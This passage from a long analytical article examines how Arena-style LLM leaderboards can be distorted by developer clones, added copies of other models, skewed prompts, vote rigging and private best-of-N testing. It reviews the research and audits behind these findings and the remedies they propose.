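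The clone is also compared with all the other models, and the results shift their estimated strengths a little. This new-competitor effect can help or hurt the developer, but Hays and colleagues prove that it becomes small when there are many models and many votes per pair. The benefit of an extra chance at first place then outweighs this effect, provided that the model has a real chance of coming first and the developer is not already almost sure to win.

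The theorem requires many votes, but it covers only cases where the winner is still uncertain. Once votes have removed all the luck, a clone is useless. The more votes there are, the closer the leading models must be for the winner to remain uncertain. The theorem does not specify how many votes or models are enough.

To estimate the gains in practice, Hays and colleagues treated the scores that Arena published on 1 January 2026 as true strengths. They simulated each leaderboard's average number of votes per pair, added one to five clones of each model in turn, and recorded the best rank among the copies. Some models gained seven or more places from a single clone. The largest gains, averaging about eight places over repeated simulations, came in the categories for coding, expert prompts and longer conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair. The gains were much smaller on the main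 text leaderboard, which had more votes per pair.

The gains from adding a clone also depend on how close the models' ratings are. Arena's first-ranked model beat the 20th only 58% of the time, a gap of about 56 points, or 3 points per place. A chance difference of a few points can therefore move a model up several places. In these simulations, a clone helped models in the middle of the ranking more than those at the very top and bottom, which gained almost nothing, partly because fewer models have ratings close to theirs.

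The simulations gave every clone a full set of new votes. On a real site with a fixed number of visitors, each clone would take votes from other models and make all the ratings noisier. Arena's rule is to finish testing every public model and publish its score, but this does not prevent the gain, because the developer does not need to hide the weaker copy.

### Making developers choose in advance

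Hays and colleagues propose a remedy called You-Rank-We-Rank, in which each developer submits a ranking of its own models. The platform calculates ratings as usual, then lowers some of them so that no model scores above one that its maker placed higher:

```
published rating(j) = lowest estimated rating among j and
                      the same developer's models ranked above j
```

Suppose a developer enters two copies of a model, and the votes happen to put one at 1,494 and the other at 1,509.

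| Estimate for the copy ranked first | Estimate for the copy ranked second | Developer's best rating without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,509 | 1,494 | 1,509 | 1,509 |
| 1,494 | 1,509 | 1,509 | 1,494 |

The developer cannot know in advance which copy will be lucky, so the two rows are equally likely. Without the remedy, the developer's best rating always comes from the luckier copy. The remedy, which does not require the platform to detect clones, ensures that the best rating is always that of the copy ranked first, as if the developer had entered only that copy.

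Even with the remedy, the new-competitor effect can leave a small advantage. In the simulations, the average gain from clones was about zero, but a few models rose by about two places.

If developers rank their models correctly, the remedy never increases the largest error in the ratings. It can still make some ratings too low on average, because when a developer has two equally good models, the one it ranks second always gets the lower estimate. In the simulations, the remedy brought the overall order closer to the true order on all six leaderboards tested. Moderate mistakes in the developers' rankings reduced this benefit, and very large mistakes made the order less accurate than it was without the remedy.

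Some developers would have a reason to misreport how their own models rank. Suppose a company has a closed model and a slightly weaker open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. Neither can top the overall leaderboard, but the open model could lead among open-weight models. If the company truthfully ranks the closed model first, an unluckily low estimate for that model pulls the open one down too. Ranking the open model first protects it. The incentive to misreport weakens as votes accumulate, though Hays and colleagues point out that the remedy also becomes less necessary.

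One variant applies the developer's order separately within each leaderboard. This removes the reason to misreport, but two models may appear in opposite orders on different leaderboards. Another variant enforces the developer's order only between models whose confidence intervals overlap. Once the votes clearly contradict the developer's order, the platform ignores it, so with enough votes the ranking is correct whatever developers reported. The intervals must hold for all models at once, so they are wider and the developer's order applies for longer.

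The proofs assume that all models enter at the same time. On a live site, a developer could enter clones one after another, ranking each new one above the last, until one did well. The platform must also know who made each model, since the rule would not apply to a clone entered through another company.

### Copies of someone else's model

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Eve Fleisig and colleagues used more than 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models to test the effect of adding copies of a model that the target beats more often than its rivals do. These copies can raise the target's rank because, when every pair of models is compared equally often, the ranking follows average win rates.

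Suppose A wins 60% of its battles on average against 54 opponents, and B wins 62%. A beats C 80% of the time, and B beats C 60%. Adding ten more copies of C raises A's average to 63.1% and lowers B's to 61.7%, so A overtakes B.

With up to ten copies, the largest gain was 15 places, for a model that rose from 19th to 4th. Most gains were between one and seven places. The models that moved most easily had many rivals rated just above them.

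These figures probably overstate what real copies would do. Fleisig and colleagues gave every copy the same results as the original, whereas a real copy would collect fresh votes. Their data contain only about 70 votes per pair, so a recorded win rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, and ten copies repeat the same error ten times. For each target, they also picked whichever model helped most, which favours models whose recorded results helped the target partly by chance. If the Bradley-Terry model were true, copies of C would not change the order of A and B in the long run.

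Fleisig and colleagues also looked for the same effect among the models already on the leaderboard. They found that 42% of models ranked at least one place higher because one other model was present. For 38% of models, the effect was larger than in any of five trials that removed the same number of battles at random. But five trials make a weak test when there are 54 models to try removing.

As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues propose harmonic weighting, which is meant to reduce the influence of preferences among weak models. It first orders the models by how many others they beat head to head. Wins by the model in place r then get the weight

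```
weight = (1 − β) + β / r
```

where β sets the strength of the correction. At β = 0 all wins count equally, and at β = 1 a win by the tenth model counts a tenth as much as a win by the first.

| β | Average of each model's largest gain from copies | Largest gain for any model | Agreement with the ordinary ranking (Kendall's τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 2.74 | 14 | 0.993 |
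| 0.5 | 2.63 | 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 | 8 | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 | 12 | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer 0.75, which cuts the largest gain from 15 places to 8 but slightly raises the average gain. A value of 0.5 lowers both and changes the order of fewer pairs, about 19 of the 1,485 compared with about 40 at 0.75.

Harmonic weighting also makes a vote's weight depend on who won, which changes the recorded odds between two models as well as that pair's influence on the ratings. At 0.75, a win by the first model counts about three times as much as a win by the tenth, which by itself adds about 195 points to the gap between them. As a result, the ratings no longer predict win rates, even if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

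The idea comes from elections in which voters rank all the candidates. Kiribati uses the ordinary Borda count for some elections, and Nauru uses a version with harmonic weights. Political scientists have found tactical votes and tactical extra candidates in both countries, but the tactics seem to be much less effective in Nauru. An arena voter compares only two models at a time, so Fleisig and colleagues had to use one overall ranking in place of each voter's own. They also tried grouping voters to get closer to the original method, but this made the rankings less stable.

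### Skewed prompts and ratings that ignore duplicates

Visitors can favour a model without voting dishonestly, by asking for things it does well. Fleisig and colleagues tested this by adding up to 10,000 battles in the language in which the target model ranked highest. Models rose by up to 15 places, and one went from 33rd to 18th with extra prompts in Hungarian.

The added battles were again copies of old ones, and some languages had as few as 20 to copy. A model's best result in such a small sample is often partly luck, and repeating it thousands of times makes the luck look like skill. In the study's regression, models gained more when their best language had fewer battles, which is consistent with this explanation. A second test is better evidence that skewed prompts matter. It sorted prompts by broad traits, such as whether they involved creativity or mathematics, and still found gains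 of up to 14 places.

Combining extra copies with skewed prompts raised one model by 45 places, more than the two largest separate gains added together. This was an extreme case, since only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten places. Both parts of the experiment relied on reused votes.

A filter for dishonest voters would not catch skewed prompts, because the votes on them are honest. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight. The platform would then have to decide what counts as a group, and a rarely used language could influence the ranking as much as English.

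Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, went further and designed ratings that ignore duplicates. They treat evaluation as a game with three players. One picks a prompt and the other two each pick a model. Each model player scores when the judge prefers its model's answer, and the prompt player scores when one answer is clearly better. The ratings come from an equilibrium, in which players may choose at random and none can gain by changing strategy alone. A model's rating is what the first model player would gain or lose by switching to it.

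A duplicate gives the players no new option, so it should not affect the result. But many games have several equilibria, and a common way of choosing one favours strategies that spread probability evenly. This method counts duplicates as separate options. With two options, A and B, an even spread gives each a probability of one half. If a copy of B is added, B and its copy together get two thirds. Liu and colleagues use a different measure of evenness that treats identical options as one.

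They tested the method on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Without duplicates, the new ranking was close to the Elo ranking, with a few models moving by a place or two. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model did badly. After 250 copies, its Elo rank had fallen considerably, but it was still first in the equilibrium ranking after 500. (The top-ranked model was Gemini 1.5 Pro itself, so the experiment is better evidence about duplicates than about which model is best.)

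An arena could not easily adopt this method, because it requires a result for every pair of models on every prompt. This small test needed 68,000 comparisons, whereas a prompt at Arena usually gets one pair. Liu and colleagues say the method can handle tens of models on ordinary hardware, but that scaling beyond that would be hard. Ignoring duplicates also means that a request made by a million people counts no more than a request made by one. The guarantee covers exact duplicates, but two clones can have different records by chance, so the method would probably not remove the extra chance at a high rating that comes from entering a second clone.

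### Leaving without voting

Skipping a vote leaves the same record as deleting it afterwards, so the effect again depends on why the vote is missing. Suppose a model has 1,000 battles against equally good opponents, and the voters in 50 of them are fans who can recognise it. The votes in the other 950 split evenly.

| What the fans do | Recorded wins and losses | False lead |
|---|---|---|
| Vote honestly every time | 500–500 | 0 |
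| Skip these battles whatever the answers | 475–475 | 0 |
| Vote honestly, but skip when their favourite's answer is worse | 500–475 | 9 points |
| Always vote for their favourite | 525–475 | 17 points |

Skipping losses is about half as effective as casting false votes, even though every recorded vote is honest. Skipping a pair regardless of the answers has the same effect as showing that pair less often, so it matters only when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. In the 60% cycle, A's supporters could raise A's rating just by skipping its battles against C.

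Deliberate manipulation can also rely on skipping. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) showed that they could recognise a chosen model from its answers more than 95% of the time. They then used about 1.7 million real votes to simulate a manipulator who votes for that model whenever it seems to appear and otherwise leaves without voting.

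| Change in rank | Votes for the model | Battles requested |
|---|---|---|
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |

When 129 models are drawn evenly, a given model appears in about one battle out of 65, so the manipulator needs about 65 battles for each useful vote. The vote counts seem to leave out false alarms, in which the manipulator mistakes another model for the target. With two answers per battle and a 5% error rate on each, false alarms would outnumber correct identifications by more than six to one and make the manipulator easier to notice.

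The pairing rule therefore largely determines how much effort manipulation takes. If a platform draws evenly from 200 models, a given model appears in one battle out of 100. A platform that shows new or leading models more often makes them easier to manipulate. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, found an example in October 2024, when they sent 100 automated prompts to the live site. A fifth of the answers came from models in the Yi-Lightning family, which was released two days later.

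In the earlier estimate with 40,000 votes per model, about 400 reversed votes would close the 7-point gap at the top of Arena's text leaderboard. A manipulator who can only add votes would need about 800. If the promoted model appears in one of every 100 battles, the manipulator would have to request about 80,000 battles. *InterPol* (2026) reports simulations in which voting against higher-ranked rivals, as well as for the promoted model, reduced the number of battles needed by half or more.

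### Votes on unrelated pairs

A manipulator can also raise a target model's rank by voting in battles where the target does not appear. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated a manipulator who votes on every battle in whichever way most helps the target. They too used about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models. Adding 20,000 votes, just over 1% of the total, raised the target about 10 places on average. Voting only on the target's own battles raised it about four places. When the target never appeared, votes on other models still raised it five or six places.

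A vote against a model just above the target can push that model below the target. A vote between two other models can also change the gap between the target and a third model, as games between B and C did in the three-player example, but this depends on uneven pairing. If all pairs were equally common and evenly matched, a vote between two models would move only those two relative to the rest. Even pairing would therefore remove some of the manipulator's influence, but the manipulator could still lower rivals by voting against them directly.

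The gain of 10 places came under ideal conditions, in which the manipulator always knew which models were answering. When the manipulator didn't know the models in half the battles, the gain fell to between four and six places. Having 100,000 honest votes arrive at the same time reduced the gain by only about one place. The targets started at about 92nd place on average, where models often have similar ratings, so these results are weak evidence about the top of the leaderboard.

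Fleisig and colleagues tried similar strategies on their smaller data set, with up to 10,000 added votes, about 10% of the total. The largest gain was 20 places, and 23 of the 55 models rose by more than ten. Gains of two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes. These results also depend on the manipulator being able to identify the models. In separate tests, guesses about which answers came from a given model were usually more than 80% correct for open-weight models, but only about 40 to 50% correct for proprietary ones.

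They found that the number of votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. When they manipulated 10% of the votes in data sets from a quarter to twice the original size, the largest gains stayed about the same. For skewed prompts and added copies, manipulation became slightly easier as the data grew. The sets larger than the original contained resampled old votes, so they tested the effect of having more votes more than the behaviour of new voters. Still, the result agrees with Broderick and colleagues' general finding that the share of the data needed to change a conclusion stays roughly constant.

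On that basis, a gain that took 2,000 votes in this data set would take about 185,000 on Arena's text leaderboard of November 2026. Smaller leaderboards, with vote totals closer to the experiment's 100,000, would be much easier to move. For ethical reasons, Fleisig and colleagues did not try to move any live ranking, so their experiments do not show how many of these votes Arena would have blocked.

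### What platforms can do about it

When Huang, Nasr and colleagues reported the problem in August 2024, Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, limits on voting speed and checks for malicious users. It worked with them on further defences, including logins and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. In the resulting paper, the platform said it knew of no attempts to manipulate the leaderboard. But Zhao and colleagues had got an automated vote past its bot checks in October 2024, casting only ties to avoid distorting the ratings.

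Logins and voting limits make manipulation harder because a manipulator needs many accounts. Statistical checks can flag users whose votes differ from the normal pattern. In simulations, Huang, Nasr and colleagues found that such a check caught crude manipulators but missed those who otherwise voted in line with the public leaderboard. Publishing slightly altered ratings would help expose these manipulators but make the leaderboard less accurate.

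Min and colleagues tested temporarily ignoring users who left 100 battles in a row without voting. This removed about 80% of the gain from voting only for the target, but it would not stop someone who votes on every battle. They also tried discarding votes for models that the ratings gave little chance of winning. Even under the strictest version, manipulators who voted on every battle still gained six or seven places. Discarding these votes would also throw out genuine upsets, making strong models look stronger than they are.

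Fleisig and colleagues recommend preventing users from viewing many comparisons without voting. But visitors who have no preference may well vote at random if they are forced to choose. Zhao and colleagues simulated careless voting by replacing 10% of the votes in the 2024 data set with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one kept its place, one rose five places and one fell five. Random votes favour no model on average, though they pull win rates towards 50%, so these changes in rank again show how close together the models were.

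Arena's public account of its defences has changed since then. LMArena's superseded *Chatbot Arena Policy* mentioned Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many users, and listed statistical methods and optional logins as planned defences. The company has since added its filter for anomalous users, but Arena's policy of April 2026 has no section on security. In its FAQ, Arena invites visitors to submit as many prompts and votes as they like. Keeping defences secret may make them harder to evade, but outsiders then can't judge how well they work.

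The older policy also promised to publish every vote behind the leaderboard from July 2025, while the April 2026 version promises only a fraction of the data. In a smaller simulation by Min and colleagues, a manipulator with access to past votes gained about five places, while one who saw only the public scores gained three. Publishing fewer votes would therefore hinder some manipulators, but it would also hinder anyone trying to check the ratings.

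## Audits of Arena: private tests, unequal sampling and removed models

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh, Nan and colleagues, is the main study of selection on the live site. They found that a few companies tested many unreleased models on it and published only the scores they chose. They also found that the site showed some models far more often than others, and that it had stopped showing most of its older models, usually without notice. Arena, then called LMArena, disputed several of the figures and much of the interpretation, but not that companies tested models privately.

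Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the leaderboard. In a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes on his weblog, they say that the site seemed to show Cohere's open-weight model Aya Expanse less often than proprietary models. They asked the organisers about this in November 2024 and learned that some companies were privately testing several variants.

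### Finding the private models

The study covers about 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Most of the battles date from April 2023 to January 2025 and come from data that the platform published or shared with Cohere. Ratings and battle counts come from snapshots of the leaderboard from January 2024 to April 2025. Neither source includes private tests, because the platform removes those battles before releasing data.

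To find the private models, the researchers ran a program that held 5,864 battles on the site between January and March 2025. It asked both models who they were and who had trained them. A model code-named "kronus", for example, identified itself as Meta's Llama 73 times. The platform discards battles like these. As a further precaution, the program then asked a question both models would answer alike, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie.

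Singh and colleagues traced 64 private models to ten developers in this way, and found 14 more that they could not attribute. Meta had 27, Google 10 and Amazon 7, while xAI and Reka had one each. A smaller search of the image-understanding leaderboard found another 16 from Meta. No academic laboratory had any.

A model's answer about who made it is imperfect evidence, because some of LMArena's own experimental models named OpenAI or Google as their maker. Seven of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on four answers or fewer, but each of the other 20 rests on at least eight. Meta was also preparing to launch Llama 4 during the three months, so the counts may overstate how much more it usually tests than its rivals do.

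Private testing was common by then. LMArena's second-anniversary post, *Celebrating Community Impact*, reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

LMArena answered the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It denied favouring large developers, saying that anyone could test as many variants as the system had room for and that larger companies submit more models because they make more. It also said it had helped Cohere test nine models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues count four such tests by Cohere on the main leaderboard, all part of their own experiments, and say that Cohere had never run one before.

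LMArena also rejected the charge that its policy was unstated, because its rules on unreleased models had been public since 1 March 2024. In those rules, LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, promised to list only models that outsiders could use. But LMArena also promised in its reply that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that every developer may test several variants. A careful reader of the old policy could have learned that private tests existed, but might not have realised that a company could enter dozens of variants and publish only one.

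### Llama 4

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, the leaderboard listed a version called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was different from the version people could download. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that the listed version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena released more than 2,000 battle results for public review, promised to add the downloadable version, and said it would update its policies.

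Voters liked the customised version. LMArena later published about 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025 and described them in *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The customised model comes ninth, 57 points behind the leader, in a sample ranking based on those conversations on LMArena's page for its public ranking code.

The rating in this case belonged to a different model from the one Meta had released. The votes could all be genuine and the rating accurate for the model tested, so the problem was not luck or the choice of pairs, and no weighting of votes can correct it. Arena now lists a model before its general release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it has tested the released version.

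### How much luck the best score contains

A developer that tests several variants and publishes only the highest score benefits from that variant's luck. The size of this benefit is easy to calculate if all the variants are equally good. An even match adds 0.25 units of information, so 3,000 votes give

```
standard error  =  173.7 / √(3,000 × 0.25)  ≈  6.3 rating points
```

The highest of 50 independent draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.25 standard errors above the mean, so the top-rated of 50 equally good variants would be rated about 14 points too high. The table gives the average excess, in rating points, for other cases.

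| Equal variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 | 8 |

LMArena ran its own simulation, based on real Arena data, and found an excess of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. This may be below 14 because ties make results less variable. If a third of votes are ties, the standard error falls to about 5.2 points and the expected excess to 12.

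*Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the platform's side on the study's simulation, called the differences between identical entries negligible. Whether they are depends on how close the competing models' scores are. A difference of 11 points is larger than the 7 that separated the top two models on Arena's text leaderboard in November 2026. It would also move a model about four places among the top 20 if the gaps between them were as small as in January 2026. Arena now shows a raw rank for each model, without ties, beside the range of ranks that its confidence interval allows. A few points of luck can therefore change the raw rank, which is the most visible number.

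The note also assumes that every variant has at least 3,000 votes. Arena's current rules require at least 1,000, although according to those rules most models collect more. At 1,000 votes, the excess for 50 equal variants is about 25 points.

Singh and colleagues arrived at much larger figures. They report a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants in their text, but about 100 points from testing ten in their summary of the same results. LMArena objected that the original graph did not simulate votes. It showed the highest of several draws from a bell curve, and the width the researchers chose for that curve determined the result. The paper now describes a simulation that generates battles and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them.

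Even so, luck alone would not produce a 50-point gain from 20 variants with 3,000 votes each. With 20 equally good variants, the best score would be 50 points too high on average only if each variant had about 170 votes. The simulated gain must come largely from smaller vote counts or real differences between the variants.

### Luck or better models

If a company's variants differ in true quality, part of the gain from picking the highest score comes from picking a better model. Suppose the variants' true ratings have a standard deviation of 26 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest score among 20 variants will then be about 50 points above their average. About 47 of those points reflect a better model, and the other 3 are luck.

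LMArena considers the 47 points a service to developers and users, because a good benchmark should help people find the best model. Singh and colleagues object that a competitor who enters only one model cannot pick the best of several variants. In one of their simulations, a family of models with a lower average score finished above a stronger family because only the weaker family's developer had tested several variants.

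These positions are compatible because the score can be accurate for the released variant and still be poor evidence of which company makes better models in general. How large an advantage is fair also depends on whether every developer knows about private testing and can afford to prepare many variants. Neither a longer test nor more votes would remove that advantage.

Singh and colleagues also tested the live site in March 2025 by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model that answers questions about images. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four models between them. LMArena replied that the copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were not evidence of a real difference.

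This reply is correct, but it does not address the concern about selection. The researchers knew that the copies were identical and wanted to see how much a developer could gain by publishing the higher score. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points for each copy. With errors of that size, two equal models would differ by about 12 points on average, and the higher score would be about 6 points too high. Chance could easily produce the observed gap of 17 points.

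They also entered two different variants of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so it probably reflects some real difference. But the paper describes the two scores as the extremes of those they obtained, so the gap is weaker evidence than it would be if the two scores had been chosen beforehand.

### Whether the test votes count

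How long a variant's early luck affects its published score depends on which votes that score includes. Until spring 2025, LMArena announced a privately tested model's score once the model had 2,000 votes, counting from the start of the test. The votes that had helped the developer choose a variant therefore also counted toward its public score.

LMArena argued that the resulting bias quickly disappears because the site keeps collecting votes from new users. The earlier selection doesn't affect these new votes, but if the old votes stay in the calculation, the new ones only dilute their upward bias.

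Suppose the top scorer among 27 equally strong variants has 3,000 test votes and a rating 13 points too high. The expected excess is still about 8 points after 2,000 fresh votes and about 3 points after 10,000. If the platform discarded the test votes, the expected excess would be zero from the first fresh vote, but the rating would be less precise. The standard error is about 7.8 points with 2,000 fresh votes alone, compared with 4.9 with all 5,000 votes.

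In its reply, LMArena said it planned to mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel. The broader rule it adopted in September 2025 gives any model first tested anonymously a "preliminary" tag until it has enough fresh votes, according to Arena's changelog.

The tag marks a score that may change, but does not correct it. Arena's policy sets no number for "enough" and does not specify whether the test votes still count after the tag is removed. Arena can exclude earlier votes. In July 2026, it restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes collected since the start of that month, although the model had joined them in June. The changelog gives no reason.

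Arena limits selection by sharing test results with the developer only after enough votes have arrived for the rating to stabilise. A developer who relies on Arena's reports therefore can't end a test when the running score happens to look good, but can still withdraw the variant early or decline to release it after seeing the result.

### How often the site showed each model

Singh and colleagues measured a model's sampling rate as the share of a day's battles in which it appeared. For each company, they reported the highest daily rate that any of its models reached between January and March 2025. That peak was 34% for Google and OpenAI, 22% for xAI, 17.9% for Meta and 3.3% for Reka. They encountered about 65 public models with their program. Drawing pairs evenly from those 65 would put each model in about 3% of battles.

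Reporting the maximum exaggerates the differences somewhat, because it is another best-of-N selection. Each daily rate came from only about 150 battles, so the rates were noisy. Google had 25 models in the sample and Reka had one, which gave Google many more chances to produce an unusually high figure. But chance alone would not turn a rate of 3% into one of 34%.

LMArena said the differences arose because it favours the best models, and the biggest laboratories often have several of them. The researchers had understood its December 2024 policy as a promise of a consistent rate for all models. The current policy allows adjustments, so the practice is easier to reconcile with the rules, though it is also harder to predict from them.

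A model with ten times as many battles as another has a standard error about a third as large. Uneven sampling can also shift the ratings themselves when preferences do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. According to Huang and colleagues, the platform's fit at the time of the audit used weights only to handle ties. The ratings therefore reflected the mix of battles the platform had shown.

LMArena has since replaced its old public code with Arena-Rank, a package it says it uses for all its leaderboards. Arena-Rank includes the reweighting that the site introduced in July 2025. But reweighting cannot remove best-of-N luck, because a variant that won more test battles than it should have keeps those wins, whatever weight the battles have.

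### Who receives the prompts

A developer also gets more information when its model appears more often. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model is hosted by a third party could request only 20% of that model's data from the platform. When Cohere ran three variants instead of one, the share of prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

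Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena objected to a figure of 8.8% for open-source models, which excluded open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma. Its own figure for open models was 40.9%.

Much of this disagreement is about categories. The researchers counted models with only downloadable weights separately from fully open-source models, which also come with material such as their training data or code. Adding the two shares gives 38.5%, close to LMArena's figure. The two sides may also have counted different things, since LMArena has said elsewhere that over 40% of battles include an open model. Each battle has two places, so open models could have filled as few as about 20% of the places.

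To test whether the prompts are useful for training, the researchers trained three versions of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much Arena data they used. They compared the versions with Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
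|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The study reports the rise from 23.5% to 49.9% as a 112% relative gain. LMArena replied that the experiment used a fixed benchmark with an AI judge and no human votes, so it did not show a gain on the leaderboard. Arena-Hard rankings correlate closely with Arena's, but this may not hold for a model trained on similar prompts. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that training on Arena data can substantially improve a model's answers to such prompts, as GPT-4o judges them, without improving its general knowledge.

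This kind of preparation can help even in a live arena, where users keep asking new things, because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. LMArena's stricter filter for very common prompts, introduced in July 2025, reduces the benefit of preparing for the most repetitive ones, but developers can still learn which subjects and styles of answer are popular with Arena's users.

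If training makes voters prefer a model's answers, its higher rating accurately reflects those voters' preferences, but it may be a poor guide for a company whose customers ask for different things.

### Models that disappeared

By spring 2025 the platform's public code listed 47 retired models. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, with no announcement. In total, 87.8% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open-source ones were retired or inactive, compared with 80% of proprietary ones. The difference is modest beside the high rate for every group, and it does not by itself show favouritism, since open models might, for instance, have been older or lower-rated on average.

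The platform's stated rules allowed it to retire a model after 3,000 votes if its series had two newer models "and/or" if more than three providers offered a strictly better model at the same or a lower price. The researchers argued that nobody could check decisions against this rule because it did not define a series, prices vary between providers, and the site offered many of the models for free.

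They ran two simulations of how removals could affect the rankings. The first had four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first kind but only 20% on the second. Over 2,000 battles, the simulated users gradually moved from the first kind of task to the second. Retiring D halfway through changed the final ranking, because D's record then came almost entirely from the earlier tasks.

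Prompts in languages other than English grew from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that wins 60% of its English battles against an average field and 50% of the rest would be rated about 53 points above average under the earlier mix and about 39 under the later one. If the platform retired the model early, the model would keep roughly the higher rating. A model that is stronger in other languages and was also retired early would keep a rating that is too low for the later mix.

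This example assumes a fairly large difference between languages. The simulation used an even larger difference, with win rates that reverse between tasks, so it demonstrates the mechanism but does not estimate its effect on Arena. The reweighting introduced in July 2025 does not solve the problem, because it balances how often models or pairs appear but does not replace old prompts with new ones.

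In the second simulation, seven models with true ratings between 1,000 and 1,450 played 2,000 battles. The Bradley-Terry fit recovered the true order when all pairs could meet, but misordered the four weakest models when only some pairs could.

By September 2024, 42% of all possible model pairs in the full Arena record had battled, so the record was much better connected than that warning might suggest. Removing models can't disconnect pairs that have already battled, because retired models' past battles still count. The risk is that too few battles link new models to old ones.

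### What Arena has changed

Singh and colleagues made five main recommendations. Arena has partly adopted some of them, but developers can still withhold the results of private tests.

| Recommendation | Arena's rules by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the scores of all tested variants and forbid withdrawal | Developers may withdraw unreleased variants, and Arena shares their results privately |
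| Set a public limit on variants per developer | Any developer may test several, subject to the system's capacity |
| Set checkable criteria for retiring models | Arena lists retired models publicly, but the policy only gives examples of reasons |
| Use the adaptive pairing rule from *Chatbot Arena* | Sampling is typically uniform, with adjustments, and the fit reweights battles |
| Publish tested models, removals and sampling rates | Arena publishes removals, some battle data and past leaderboards, but not a full record of private tests |

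The new retirement rules are less precise than the old ones in that Arena no longer specifies a minimum number of votes or how many better alternatives must exist before a model is retired. The researchers had proposed retiring the lowest-rated 30% within each group of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models, once their ratings had settled. That rule would be easier to check and would keep strong models from every group active.

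The third and fourth rows of the table concern how precisely the ratings measure the models on the site. The adaptive rule in *Chatbot Arena* slightly reduces the number of votes needed to estimate scores, but it would not address private variants whose scores are never published.

Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts it took to get a good result, but an extra attempt would still be an advantage, as the earlier results on clones show. Excluding the test votes from the public score would remove the luck, but the researchers did not recommend this. Disclosing the number of variants would at least let readers estimate the luck from a table like the one above.

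Since the audit, Arena has also begun to sell evaluations to the developers it ranks. According to its FAQ, a code-named model joins the leaderboard only if it meets both Arena's requirements and "the company's criteria for public release". A paying customer may therefore also decide whether a score becomes public. This is a conflict of interest, though neither the audit nor Arena's reply contains evidence that payment changes a model's rating. The leaderboard policy has no separate rules for paying customers.

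### What an outside audit cannot see

Singh and colleagues could count only the private models that their program encountered on Arena. The program ran for three months and could miss models that appeared rarely or refused to identify themselves. The researchers also had no complete list of entries, no scores for the withdrawn variants and no record of how many votes each variant had received before its developer chose one. They therefore could not measure how much of the published Llama 4 score was due to luck.

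The platform filters its data before releasing them. Outsiders cannot check which votes it removed, or how many visitors saw two answers and left without voting. Pair counts show how often models met in the released data, but not the probabilities that the platform intended to use for choosing pairs at each moment.

Recalculating the ratings from a public sample with Arena-Rank can reveal errors in the calculation, but not selection made before Arena released the sample. If a developer tested 27 variants and only one appears in the data, that variant's luck will still affect its recalculated rating, even if the code is correct and uses every available vote.

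Arena has since released the history of its published leaderboards, covering almost three years and ten arenas. Outsiders could use it to check whether the scores of privately tested models fall on average as fresh votes arrive, as they should if luck contributes much to launch scores. Changes in prompts and competitors could also lower the scores. To separate these causes, an auditor would need the test votes and the fresh votes for each model, including the variants that never reached the leaderboard.

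## The record of chess ratings, where players choose their opponents

Selection happens in public in chess, whereas outsiders have to infer much of it at Arena from incomplete data. Professional players largely determine whom they play by deciding which tournaments to enter, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) publishes new ratings every month. A high rating brings invitations to strong events. Until recently, it could also qualify a player for the Candidates Tournament, an eight-player event whose winner challenges the world champion.

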